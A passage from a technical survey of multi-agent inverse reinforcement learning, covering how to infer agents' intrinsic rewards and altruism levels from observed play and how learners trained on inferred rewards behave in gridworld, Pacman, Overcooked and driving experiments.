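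An observer who sees the 73% and knows η can work out that pulling is worth 1 more to the puller than waiting. But the observer then has only one equation, r + 10λ = 1, for two unknowns, where r is the puller's intrinsic reward for pulling and λ is the weight it gives to the walker's reward. A selfish agent that enjoys pulling (r = 1, λ = 0) and the real puller both satisfy this equation.

### What one equilibrium leaves open

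Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which rewards are compatible with an observed Nash equilibrium. One of their examples is the Stag Hunt, where hunting a hare is the safe alternative. If an observer sees both players hunt the stag, each player's reward for doing so must be at least as high as the reward for switching to the hare while the other keeps hunting the stag. This gives one inequality per player, and the rewards for all other outcomes can be anything.

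Freihaut and Ramponi give two sets of rewards that both fit recordings of players successfully hunting a stag together. In the first, hunting the stag is best whatever the other player does, so cooperating carries no risk. In the second, a player who chases the hare while the other hunts the stag gets 2 and the other gets −1, but if both chase the hare, each gets −10. A player would therefore do better to hunt the stag if the other chased the hare. A learner that takes one player's place would need to know what happens to the other player when the learner doesn't join the hunt, and recordings of successful hunts don't show this.

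In single-agent IRL, many rewards also fit the observed behaviour, but all optimal policies for a given reward have the same value. Two equilibria of one game can have very different values. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore measure the error in an inferred reward by the *Nash imitation gap*, which is how much any one agent could gain in the true game by deviating from the policies derived from the inferred reward. They also derive how many samples are enough to keep this gap small, assuming the observer can sample any state and joint action. This sample size grows with the number of joint actions, which is 25 for two agents with five actions each and 625 for four.

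To narrow down the rewards, Freihaut and Ramponi propose games in which agents also get a bonus for entropy, so that their equilibria are QREs. Each agent's choice probabilities then give an equation for the rewards, whereas a Nash equilibrium gives only an inequality. Freihaut and Ramponi also present the bonus as a way to make the equilibrium unique, but this requires enough noise. Suppose two agents each earn 10 if they choose the same one of two doors, and η is 1. This game has three QREs, in which both agents choose the left door almost every time, both choose the right door almost every time, or both choose at random. This is a problem for methods that compute the equilibrium from a candidate reward, because they have to pick one of the three.

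### Inferring rewards from a single group

Yu and colleagues extended adversarial IRL to several agents. A QRE is defined only by the equations it satisfies, so it does not directly give the probability of a recorded joint action. They replaced it with a related equilibrium that does. This equilibrium is the distribution of joint actions that play settles into when agents repeatedly take turns redrawing their actions by the softmax rule while the others' actions stay fixed. The method approximates the probability of a joint action by multiplying together each agent's probability of its action given the others' actions. It trains one reward function per agent and a separate shaping term meant to absorb the shaping ambiguity.

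The method was tested on simulated agents that move around a plane, using 200 recorded episodes of 50 steps. In a competitive game, one agent tried to reach a target and another tried to keep it away. The inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for a multi-agent version of GAIL. In the cooperative games, the method also inferred strongly correlated rewards for the agents, although it had no prior information that they were cooperating. But these correlations do not show whether the method recovered the scale of the rewards, which a learner needs to weigh one agent's gain against another's loss.

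*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja et al., 2025) introduces multi-agent marginal Q-learning (MAMQL), which learns each agent's averaged Q-function Q̄ᵢ from the definition of the QRE. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, Q̄ᵢ is an ordinary single-agent Q-function, so an existing single-agent method, IQ-Learn, can fit it to the demonstrations. MAMQL then subtracts the discounted value of the next state from Q̄ᵢ to get a reward. The table shows the average returns of policies trained this way in three simulated environments.

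| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Road junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour, worth 1, and purple gems, worth 6, which they can pick up only if both stand on one at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In a junction task, four cars earn 2 for arriving and lose 4 for a collision. Treating each agent separately failed completely in Overcooked, where a cook's actions are useful only if the other cook does its part.

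These results mainly show how well the policies copy the experts. Haynam and colleagues also report more accurate rewards than a multi-agent version of IQ-Learn produces, but their method does not separate an agent's own interests from its concern for others. In the room with the door, it would show only that pulling is worth 1 to the puller.

Both methods assume that each agent already responds correctly to the others' behaviour, which is unlikely for people who have just met. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) instead models how team members form opinions of one another. The method starts with a few candidate profiles, such as a teammate who cares only about the task or only about helping. For each step of the recordings, it calculates how probable each profile would have seemed to the observing teammate. It then runs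 maximum-entropy IRL for one agent at a time, simulating the teammate according to these probabilities.

To test the method, Wu and colleagues recorded 16 runs, each of 25 steps, of a simulated rescue mission in which a medic and an explorer both had to be present to evacuate a victim. The inferred rewards led to behaviour similar to the recordings, but the explorer's concern for the medic was hard to estimate. The explorer's true reward gave a weight of 0.25 to its distance from a medic calling for help. The inferred weight was 0.01 when the method simulated the medic using the medic's true reward, 0.62 when that reward was one of three candidate profiles, and 0.26 when the profiles did not include it. When the method assumed that the teammate had the opposite goals, the weights never settled. An estimate of how much one agent cares about helping can depend heavily on what the observer assumes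 about the other agent.

### Watching the same agent with different partners

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, set out to infer intrinsic rewards and altruism separately. They assume that the effective reward of agent i in a group of n agents is

Rᵢ = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + λᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ rₖ(s, aₖ)

The sum runs over the other agents in the group, so the altruism level λᵢ multiplies their average intrinsic reward. A negative λ makes an agent spiteful. If all agents have λ = −1, their effective rewards sum to 0 and the game is purely competitive. If all have λ = n − 1, they all maximise the group's total intrinsic reward.

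The model assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards, that each agent is equally altruistic towards all the others, and that each agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider the last assumption harmless, because the state can record the effects of what others do. The first two are more restrictive for people, who often misjudge what others want and treat friends better than strangers.

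The table shows why changing the partner helps. It lists four explanations for why a puller pulls 73% of the time for the walker, and what each predicts if the new partner gets nothing from an open door.

| Intrinsic reward for pulling | Altruism level λ | Pulls for the walker | Pulls for a partner who gains nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| −1 | 0.2 | 73% | 27% |
| −9 | 1 | 73% | 0.01% |
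| 3 | −0.2 | 73% | 95% |

With the new partner, the puller's concern for others no longer matters, so its behaviour reveals its intrinsic reward. The observer can then use the first pair to find λ. It must also infer from the walker's own behaviour that the walker values the door at 10. A new partner who also valued the door at 10 would add no information.

In a game with many states, the shaping ambiguity makes this harder. Proposition 1 of Villin and Dimitrakakis covers an observer who knows η and every agent's altruism level and sees the QRE of one group exactly. Even then, each intrinsic reward remains uncertain by a term of the form

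δrᵢ(s, a) = γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) φ(s′) − φ(s)

where φ is any function of the state. This is the shaping term from single-agent IRL, with one difference. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if agent i takes action a and the *other agents follow their observed policies*. The term is therefore an average over what these particular partners tend to do.

If the agent joins a different group, the transition probabilities T change, and a false reward that explained its behaviour in the first group will usually predict the wrong behaviour in the second. To fit both groups, a false reward needs a function φ for the first and φ′ for the second that give the same δrᵢ for every state and action. Adding a constant to the reward everywhere always meets this requirement. The *rank condition* rules out every other change by requiring that the transition probabilities for all actions in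 both groups, stacked into one matrix, have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The condition fails if both groups lead to the same transitions, however many recordings the observer has.

If only one agent is observed in two groups, the observer cannot fully determine that agent's reward when it is altruistic. Something it seems to enjoy in a particular state could be something its partners enjoy there. If every agent appears in two groups and each pair of groups satisfies the rank condition, this ambiguity disappears too, and the observer can recover every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant (Theorem 1). One extra agent is enough to form these groups. For example, when three agents play in pairs, each agent appears in two of the three possible pairs.

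The proof supposes that the observer has the wrong λ for one agent and tries to make up for the error elsewhere:

- The value function cannot absorb the error. In two suitable groups it can shift only by a constant, while the effect of a wrong λ differs from state to state.
- The agent's own intrinsic reward cannot absorb it either, because the correction would have to be the same in both groups, and the partners behave differently.
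- Changing the partners' rewards would make their own behaviour inconsistent with the recordings. If the observer halves the puller's λ to 0.1, it has to raise the value of the open door to 20, and a walker who valued it that much would make even fewer mistakes.

The proof also takes for granted that at least one partner prefers some state to another. If none does, altruists and egoists behave alike, and no choice of groups will separate them.

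The assumption that all agents are equally careful also matters. Suppose the walker's η is only half of what the observer thinks, so the walker makes more mistakes than the observer expects. The observer will then estimate the value of the door at 5 and need a λ of 0.4 to explain why the puller pulls, overestimating the puller's altruism by a factor of two.

Besides observing agents with different partners, researchers can look for extra evidence in recordings of agents that are still learning, as An and Du (2026) do in *DIML*. Different payoff rules can lead to the same equilibrium, but agents may approach it in different ways because how they adjust depends on what they would have earned from other actions. An and Du infer a payoff rule that someone has imposed on all the agents, such as a toll, rather than the agents' private preferences. Their method needs a model of how the agents learn.

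### The direct and the policy-oriented method

Theorem 1 assumes perfect knowledge of the agents' policies. Villin and Dimitrakakis use Bayesian inference when they have only a limited number of recordings. They developed two methods that each combine the evidence from all groups and return many plausible sets of rewards and altruism levels.

The **direct method** starts from a candidate set of intrinsic rewards and altruism levels. It computes the QRE each group would reach with them, then calculates the probability of the recorded actions under that QRE. Since η is unknown, the method draws values for it from a prior. It adjusts the candidate towards a better fit, adds random noise to explore alternatives, and repeats. The method is slow because each adjustment requires computing new equilibria.

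The **policy-oriented method** avoids computing equilibria. For each group, it first samples joint policies that could have produced the recordings. It then looks for rewards under which these policies are nearly optimal. A candidate's probability falls exponentially with a *gap* that measures how far the policies are from optimal. Villin and Dimitrakakis tried two gaps:

- The *QRE imitation gap* is the most that any agent could gain by switching to its best response, with the entropy bonus included.
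- The *policy stability gap* compares each agent's policy with the softmax response to the others' current policies. It is 0 if the policies form a QRE. It takes much less computation, because the method only has to evaluate the policies it already has.

The second method tolerates agents that are not exactly in equilibrium, but their systematic mistakes can still distort its results because both gaps measure the distance from noisily rational play. Villin and Dimitrakakis present the method as free of assumptions about rationality, though they acknowledge that it is unclear whether the gaps capture human irrationality.

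### Results in random games

The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. The players were drawn from four agents, giving four possible groups of three. Altruism levels were random numbers between −5 and 5, and each agent had an intrinsic reward of 1 for some random combinations of state and action and 0 for the rest. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or split evenly among the four. Random guessing would give an error of 1.

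| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, policy stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-oriented, QRE imitation gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | – | 3.313 |

For the policy-oriented method with the policy stability gap, using four groups instead of one reduced the error in λ from 0.352 to 0.024, a factor of about 15, and the error in the intrinsic rewards by a factor of about 7. Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted the two older methods to the same reward model and gave them the true η, but did not extend them to several groups. The fair comparison for MAMQL's λ error of 0.855 is therefore the one-group error of 0.352.

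The direct method hardly needed the extra groups, which is surprising given Proposition 1. This is probably because it had other information for choosing between the rewards that fit. It restricted intrinsic rewards to between 0 and 1, which rules out many shaped versions, and its prior favoured some rewards over others. The recordings also came from exactly the kind of equilibrium it assumes. It lost its advantage in games with four players, 16 states and a pool of six agents, where it became less accurate as the number of recordings grew. In those games, inference from one group was very difficult, and using five groups helped a lot. Using more groups did not always help further, since each then had fewer recordings.

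In further tests, when Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior over rewards nearly uniform, the estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than guesses. Both methods also did worse when the agents acted almost at random or almost without mistakes. Perfectly known policies determine the rewards (Theorem 1), but an observer working from real recordings still needs a reasonable idea of what rewards to expect.

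### A kitchen with antisocial cooks

Villin and Dimitrakakis also tested whether a learner could use the inferred rewards to help someone. They built a small Overcooked-style kitchen with 3,420 states and three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. The first chef earned a reward for delivering soup, the second for cooking or delivering it, and the third for cooking it. All three were slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, so the recordings contained no helpful behaviour.

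Each method received 1,000 recordings, either of one pair or of all three pairs. The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI partner that maximised

r̂(replaced chef) + λ × r̂(remaining chef)

where r̂ is an inferred intrinsic reward and λ can be any altruism level they choose. The remaining chef now pursued its own true reward and no longer tried to harm anyone. The researchers measured how well it did compared with a chef whose AI partner knew the true rewards.

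| Source of the AI partner | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the remaining chef's value |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented method, three pairs | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Policy-oriented method, one pair | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying a recorded chef | – | 0.548 |

With recordings of all three pairs, the AI partner behaved almost like one that knew the true rewards, at every altruism level from hostile to helpful. It learned to help even though the chefs it observed never helped. The errors in λ were small for all methods (0.008 with three pairs and 0.080 for MAMQL), but this means little because all true levels were close to 0 on a scale from −5 to 5. If random guesses cover the whole scale, always guessing 0 would give an error of only about 0.003.

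As Villin and Dimitrakakis raised the intended altruism of the partner built with MAMQL, the remaining chef did no better, and in some cases did worse. Their main warning, based on this result, is that models tuned to be kind "may in fact behave adversarially" if the observer has not separated intrinsic rewards from altruism.

Part of this follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose both recorded chefs have λ = −0.25, and the observer mistakes their effective rewards for intrinsic ones. A partner in the first chef's place with an intended altruism of 0.2 then maximises

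(r₁ − 0.25 r₂) + 0.2 × (r₂ − 0.25 r₁) = 0.95 r₁ − 0.05 r₂

The learner is meant to be kind to the second chef but gives that chef's reward a negative weight. It starts to help only when its intended altruism exceeds 0.25.

This kind of mixing can delay the benefit, but it does not explain why a chef would do worse as the intended altruism rises. For that to happen, the inferred reward must be wrong about which events are good for the chef, for example because of leftover shaping.

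### When leftover shaping harms the learner

Yu and colleagues cite Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko's result that shaping does not change the set of Nash equilibria of a game. Even so, whether a learner can safely add a shaped reward to its own depends on how the learner uses the shaped reward. The following derivation, which is not a published result, shows this.

Suppose the inferred reward is the true one plus γφ(s′) − φ(s), where s′ is the state that actually follows. If the social weight w is constant, the learner receives an extra w × (γφ(s′) − φ(s)) at each step. This is a shaping term with wφ in place of φ, so the terms cancel over an episode and the learner's best policy stays the same, whatever the other agents do. This result also requires φ to be 0 wherever an episode can end, and the learner to receive the term on every step, including steps that never occurred in the recordings.

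If the weight varies from state to state, the terms no longer cancel. The sum over an episode becomes

−w(s₀) φ(s₀) + Σ γ^t [w(sₜ₋₁) − w(sₜ)] φ(sₜ)

with t running from 1. The learner gains or loses something each time the weight changes, even if nothing happens to the other agent. Suppose it counts another agent's reward with a weight of 1/2 while they are in the same room and ignores it otherwise. Let φ be 0 when they are together and 10 when they are apart, and let γ be 0.9. The learner then earns 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 each time it leaves the room. With a constant weight it would lose 5 on its return, which cancels the gain after discounting. With the varying weight it loses nothing, so it can collect 4.5 again and again by walking in and out.

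A third case arises from the shaping term in Proposition 1, which averages over next states. This average reflects how the other agents behaved in the recordings. If the learner replaces one of them and behaves differently, the average becomes wrong, but the inferred reward still contains it.

Suppose the puller opened the door in one step out of five in the recordings, and the learner now takes over the lever. The walker waits while the door is shut and goes through when it opens, which ends the episode. Let φ be 10 when the door is open and 0 otherwise, and let γ again be 0.9. While the door is shut, the averaged shaping term is 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8. The table compares the walker's true reward with the two shaped versions.

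| | True reward | Shaped with the actual next state | Shaped with the average from the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door stays shut for a step | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Door opens | 0 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Walker goes through | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted total if the learner opens the door at once | 9 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Discounted total if it never opens the door | 0 | 0 | 18 |

All three reward functions explain the walker's recorded behaviour equally well. If the learner uses the actual next state, it correctly infers that opening the door is worth 9 to the walker. If it uses the average, the walker seems to like standing in front of shut doors. Raising the social weight then only makes the learner more inclined to wait, as with an inferred reward of the wrong sign. This matches what happened to some of the chefs, although nobody has checked whether leftover shaping was the cause there. The AI partner replaced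 one of the recorded chefs, and the remaining chef changed its behaviour too.

The adversarial method of Yu and colleagues reduces this risk because it learns the shaping term separately, using actual next states, and leaves it out of the final reward. MAMQL is more exposed because the rewards it infers are averages over the other agents' policies. Observing every agent in two suitable groups removes the problem almost entirely, since the inferred rewards can then be wrong only by a constant. Even a constant can matter if the learner can affect how long an episode lasts. Under its original rules, Escape Room ends when an agent gets out, so a learner whose inferred reward is too high by the same amount at every step can gain reward by keeping everyone inside.

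### Estimating how selfish drivers are

The observed agents in all of these experiments were simulated. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting et al., 2019) applied a related idea to people. It describes each driver by a social value orientation in its weighted-sum form, an angle whose tangent is λ. The method treats traffic as a game in which each driver responds to the others, and estimates the angles from how the cars move. Including the angles reduced the error in predicted trajectories by 25% on recordings of motorway traffic.

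The task is easier than Villin and Dimitrakakis's because the method starts with a model of what drivers want for themselves and only has to estimate the angle. A single encounter can then be informative, so an autonomous car can update its estimate as it drives. But the estimate depends on that model. If the model assumes that everyone is in a hurry, a driver who slows down because they are not will look altruistic. Villin and Dimitrakakis note that later researchers have also used maximum-entropy multi-agent IRL to analyse how people drive, but they argue that such methods do not separate a driver's intrinsic rewards from their social preferences.

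## What happens when an agent is trained on its own reward plus an inferred one?

The easiest setting to study has one learner and one observed agent whose policy never changes. Because the observed agent doesn't adapt to the learner, the problems with equilibria and hidden altruism described above don't arise. Senadeera and colleagues, whose way of rescaling inferred rewards came up earlier, built a complete system for this setting, the *sympathy framework*. They want their learner to finish its own task while helping the observed agent, or at least not harming it. They assume that some policy achieves both, even if it earns less than the best selfish policy.

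### The training loop

The two agents move in turns. The learner sees the states and actions of both, but only its own reward. All parts of the framework learn at the same time:

1. The learner usually takes the action with the highest value in its *sympathetic Q-function*, and sometimes a random one. The observed agent then makes its move, and the learner stores what happened.
2. A classifier learns to predict the observed agent's actions. Its scores serve as that agent's Q-function, as in the method of Klein and colleagues.
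3. From time to time, a regression turns these scores into a reward weight for each feature, such as eating a pellet or opening a door. It uses each distinct transition only once, however often it occurred.
4. The framework rescales the inferred weights as described earlier, so that their ℓ1 norm (the sum of their absolute values) equals that of the learner's own weights.
5. The learner updates two Q-functions from the same stored steps. The *selfish Q-function* uses only the task reward, and estimates how well the learner could do if it cared only about itself. The sympathetic Q-function uses the combined reward.
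6. A next-state model learns to predict where each of the learner's actions would lead.

The combined reward is the usual weighted sum, with weight β (the degree of selfishness) on the task reward and 1 − β on the inferred reward. The learner recalculates it each time it reuses a stored step, because β and the inferred weights keep changing during training.

### A degree of selfishness that changes with the situation

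A learner with a fixed social weight gives the other agent the same consideration in every situation, including when that agent is about to kill it. Senadeera and colleagues wanted a learner that protects itself in danger and is considerate otherwise. They therefore calculate β anew for each state and action:

β = sigmoid(c · ρ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−cρ))

The number ρ compares how well off the two agents are just after the learner's action. To calculate it, the framework takes the highest value in the observed agent's inferred Q-function in the new state and subtracts the highest value in the learner's selfish Q-function. It then divides this gap by the largest absolute gap that the next-state model predicts across all the actions the learner could have taken. If the predictions are accurate, ρ lies between −1 and 1. The learner becomes more selfish when ρ is positive, meaning the observed agent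 is better off, and more considerate when ρ is negative.

The designer chooses the sensitivity c. The table shows β for three moves that Pacman might make near a ghost, with invented values for the two Q-functions.

| Move | Ghost's value | Pacman's value | Gap | ρ | β at c = 0.5 | β at c = 1 | β at c = 3 | β at c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the ghost | −20 | 40 | −60 | −1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
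| Keep away | 0 | 30 | −30 | −0.5 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Walk into a trap | 10 | −50 | 60 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

At c = 0, β is 0.5 in every situation. When c is large, even small gaps push β close to 0 or 1. Senadeera and colleagues recommend c = 1 as a rule of thumb.

The formula depends on how well off the agents are after an action, not on how much the action changed their prospects. If the learner is far ahead whatever it does, β is low for all its actions, including those that make no difference to the other agent. This resembles inequity aversion, which also makes an agent generous only when it is ahead. But β never gives the other agent's reward a negative weight, so a learner that has fallen behind gains nothing from reducing the other agent's reward.

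A more serious problem is that the formula compares two Q-functions that may not be comparable. The classifier only has to get the differences between actions within a state right. Adding 1,000 to all of its scores would not change the actions it predicts, but it would make the observed agent look better off everywhere. In the example above, β at c = 1 would then be between 0.71 and 0.73 for every move. The rescaling in step 4 does not prevent this, because it applies to the reward weights, while the formula for ρ uses the classifier's unscaled Q-function. Senadeera and colleagues assume that the two agents' rewards have comparable ranges.

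A changing β also removes the protection against leftover shaping that a constant social weight gives. In principle, this learner could collect reward by moving back and forth between states with different values of β, like the earlier agent that kept walking in and out of a room.

### Pacman and the ghost

Senadeera and colleagues first tested the framework in Pacman, on mazes of three sizes. The learner plays Pacman and observes a single ghost, which chases Pacman 80% of the time and moves at random otherwise. Pacman earns 10 points for each pellet and 100 for eating them all, loses 500 if the ghost catches it, and loses 1 for each step on which nothing else happens. After eating a power pellet, Pacman can attack the ghost for a while. An attack sends the ghost back to its starting point and earns Pacman 50 points, which gives a selfish learner a reason to attack.

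The baselines were a selfish learner (β = 1), a fully altruistic one (β = 0) and learners with constant values in between. With c = 1, the sympathetic learner won more often than the selfish learner and attacked the ghost less. Senadeera and colleagues suspect that its policy was easier to learn, since it only had to avoid the ghost, whether or not a power pellet was active. Some constant values of β also led to many wins and few attacks, but a designer would have to know in advance which to choose.

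In the smallest maze, β averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pacman killed. The formula was designed to produce this pattern, but at c = 1, accurate predictions would keep ρ at or below 1 and β at or below 0.73. A β of 0.86 requires a ρ of about 1.8. The next-state model probably failed to predict some of the states in which Pacman dies, so the actual gap was larger than any of the predicted ones. This error helped Pacman by making it more protective of itself.

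The inferred rewards mattered at least as much as β. The framework inferred that the ghost gets −290 when Pacman harms it and 28 when it kills Pacman. Multiplying out the reported averages gives a rough idea of what the learner was trained on:

- Harming the ghost: 0.27 × 50 + 0.73 × (−290) ≈ −198
- Getting killed: 0.86 × (−500) + 0.14 × 28 ≈ −426

With a constant β of 0.5 and the same inferred rewards, these would be −120 and −236. The learner would therefore have had reason to avoid both events anyway, and the changing β strengthened it. Pacman also behaved much the same at every value of c except 0.

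The ghost's inferred weight for each ordinary step is −257, compared with −1 for Pacman, which looks wrong. Part of the difference may come from the arbitrary level of the classifier's scores, since lowering them all by the same amount lowers the recovered reward of every step. Rescaling then makes the problem worse. The absolute values of Pacman's weights add up to 661, including 500 for dying. The framework gives the ghost's weights the same total, and about two fifths of it goes to ordinary steps. With a β of 0.5, an ordinary step has a combined reward of −129, so four of them penalise the learner more than dying does. Pacman still won often, but a learner in this position could come to prefer ending the episode quickly.

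### Two doors

The second set of experiments resembles the room with the lever. The learner earns 10 for each of its own pellets and 5 for collecting them all, and loses 1 for each move. Only the learner can open a door, and it loses another 1 for doing so. The observed agent collects pellets of a different colour and makes a random move 20% of the time. An episode ends when the learner has collected all its pellets, or after 1,000 moves.

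In the first layout, the observed agent starts behind the closed door and cannot reach any pellets until the learner opens it. In the second, the observed agent can move around freely, and only one of its pellets is behind the door. The framework inferred quite different rewards for it in the two layouts:

| Event | Inferred reward, first layout | Inferred reward, second layout |
|---|---|---|
| Door opens (first layout) or is open (second layout) | 10.8 | −2.3 |
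| Observed agent eats one of its pellets | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Learner eats one of its pellets | −1.7 | −3.3 |
| Ordinary step | −1.9 | −4.2 |

The sympathetic learner usually opened the door in the first layout and also finished its own task. In the second layout, it won about as often but opened the door less. Senadeera and colleagues attribute the difference in door opening to the delay before the observed agent benefits. In the first layout, opening the door changes the observed agent's prospects immediately, and the regression gives the door a high reward. In the second, the observed agent may be anywhere when the door opens, and may not go for the extra pellet until much later.

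If the observed agent's only reward comes from eating its pellets, the correct weight for the door is 0 in both layouts. An open door is useful only because of the pellets behind it, and a Q-function should account for that. So the 10.8 is also an error, but it helps by rewarding the learner immediately for opening the door. With the reported β of 0.29, opening the door is worth 0.29 × (−1) + 0.71 × 10.8 ≈ 7.4 to the learner. In the second layout, where β was 0.57, it is worth about −1.6. The door feature also stays active there for as long as the door is open, so the negative weight keeps reducing the learner's reward on later steps. The reward of 3.2 when the observed agent eats can still make opening the door worthwhile, but the learner has to connect that reward to having opened the door many steps earlier.

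The observed agent also seems to dislike it when the learner eats. In fact it loses nothing by this, except that the learner's last pellet ends the episode. This error affects the learner's own task. In the second layout, one of its pellets has a combined reward of

β × 10 − (1 − β) × 3.3

which is negative when β is below 0.25. At c = 1, β cannot fall below 0.27 if the next-state model is accurate, so a pellet is always worth at least a little. At c = 3, β can fall to 0.05, and the same pellet can be worth −2.6. In the experiments, learners with a higher c did open the door more often but won less often, and Senadeera and colleagues explain the lower win rate by this combination of a small β and a negative inferred reward. Some constant values of β had a similar effect.

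In the second layout, a higher c also makes the learner give up its own pellets for the sake of an agent that does not want them. A designer who only looked at how often the door opened would miss this and could easily conclude that a higher c makes the learner kinder.

### A rerun in four similar games

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) reran the framework as a baseline for a newer method, using two games with a door and two in which the agents can harm each other. In the harm games, the observed agent can attack the learner until the learner steps on a button. The learner can then attack for a limited time and earns a reward for doing so. The table shows the share of episodes in which each event occurred.

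| Game | Event | Selfish learner | Sympathetic learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agent behind the door | Learner opens the door | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| | Learner wins | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| One pellet behind the door | Learner opens the door | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| | Learner wins | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Harm game, both agents collect pellets | Learner harms the other | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| | Learner wins | 0.46 | 0.26 |
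| Harm game, observed agent only attacks | Learner harms the other | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| | Learner wins | 0.73 | 0.31 |

The framework clearly worked only in the first game, where the benefit is immediate. The differences between the door rates in the second game (0.09 and 0.17) and between the harm rates in the third (0.50 and 0.45) are within the reported margins of error. In the last game the learner did less harm, but it also won less than half as often. The framework's advantage over selfish learners in Pacman therefore did not carry over to these games.

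In the third game, the framework inferred large negative rewards for ordinary steps and for pressing the button, but it did not infer that the observed agent minds being harmed. In the *EMOTE* paper, Senadeera and colleagues attribute the poor results to the ℓ1 rescaling. The rescaling fixes only the total size of the weights, so when one is far too large, the others must be too small. Their newer method avoids this by estimating the observed agent's values from the learner's own.

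### More than one observed agent

The original framework handles one observed agent with a fixed policy and a small set of discrete actions, and it assumes that both agents' rewards depend on the same features. Senadeera and colleagues name several observed agents, continuous actions and different features as future work. Allowing for different features matters most when the observed agent is a person. Senadeera (2022) notes in *Empathetic Reinforcement Learning Agents* that humans are likely to care about far more things than the features a robot has for its own task. A robot with no feature for noise cannot infer that someone dislikes noise, and it may attribute the person's reaction to whatever else was happening at the time.

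The *EMOTE* paper includes a game with two observed agents, again with fixed policies. All three agents collect pellets of their own colour. The learner can step on the others' pellets, which removes them without earning it anything, and a selfish learner does so when they are in its way. The researchers inferred a separate reward for each observed agent and trained the learner on

w × (inferred reward 1 + inferred reward 2) + (1 − w) × task reward

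with a constant w. They compared several IRL methods:

| Source of the inferred rewards | Learner wins | Pellets taken from agent 1 | Pellets taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (selfish) | 0.95 | 2.38 | 1.66 |
| Klein and colleagues' method | 0.87 | 1.87 | 1.33 |
| Relative entropy IRL | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.26 |
| Structured classification IRL | 0.96 | 2.29 | 1.72 |

With the two better methods, the learner took about a fifth fewer pellets than the selfish one. This is weak evidence because the margins of error are around 0.3 to 0.4 pellets, though both methods showed the reduction for both observed agents. With structured classification, an earlier method from Klein's group, the learner took about as many pellets as it did without inferred rewards, which suggests that not every inferred reward makes a learner more considerate.

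### Observed agents that react to the learner

A person would respond to what the learner does. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* is an early example of a system that takes this into account, although its car plans its route a few moments ahead instead of learning by trial and error. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, assume that the car knows the human driver's cost function. For every manoeuvre it considers, the car predicts the human's best response and what that response costs the human. It then minimises

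own cost + λ × max(0, human's cost − human's cost in the alternative)

The designer picks the "alternative" situation for comparison. In it, the car might be absent, do everything it can to help the human, or carry on as before. In simulations, cars with a higher λ left larger gaps when changing lanes, and waited at a junction for an oncoming human to pass. The choice of alternative mattered when a human wanted to turn right into the path of the car. A car that compared its behaviour with carrying on as before went first, since the human would have had to slow down anyway. With either of the other two comparisons, it let the human go first.

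Unlike the sympathy framework's β, this formula measures what the learner's action changes. But it gives no credit for leaving someone better off than in the alternative. A learner at the lever would therefore keep the door shut if the alternative was its own absence, because the door would be shut in that case too. It would open the door only if the alternative was a learner that helps as much as it can.

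More recent methods infer the reward of an agent that reacts to the learner. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that alternates between two steps. It plays with the observed agent and looks for the reward that makes that agent's actions most likely, given that each responds to the other. It then adjusts its own policy to earn more reward, taking into account how the other agent would respond. In four simulated environments, the results came close to those of a method that knew both true rewards.

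Mao and colleagues use the inferred reward only for prediction, and their learner maximises its own reward. In one experiment, the learner controls two agents that know which of two landmarks is the target and must keep an adversary from finding out. The learner observes the adversary and infers its reward, which makes the learner better at deceiving it. It scored 4.84, compared with 5.03 for the method that knew the true rewards. To make such a learner considerate, a designer would have to train it on a combination of its own reward and the inferred one, which Mao and colleagues did not do.

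Interaction can also help a learner infer another agent's reward. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, studied a learner that does not know the reward it shares with its partner. The partner knows the reward and responds to the learner's policy. They found that the learner can infer the reward efficiently if its policy strongly affects the outcomes of the partner's actions. At the lever, for example, the learner could open the door a few times and see whether the other agent walks through, which it could never find out by only watching the agent in front of a shut door. Selfishness does not arise in this setting because the two agents share one reward, but the same kind of experiment should be just as informative when their rewards differ.

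### When all agents learn

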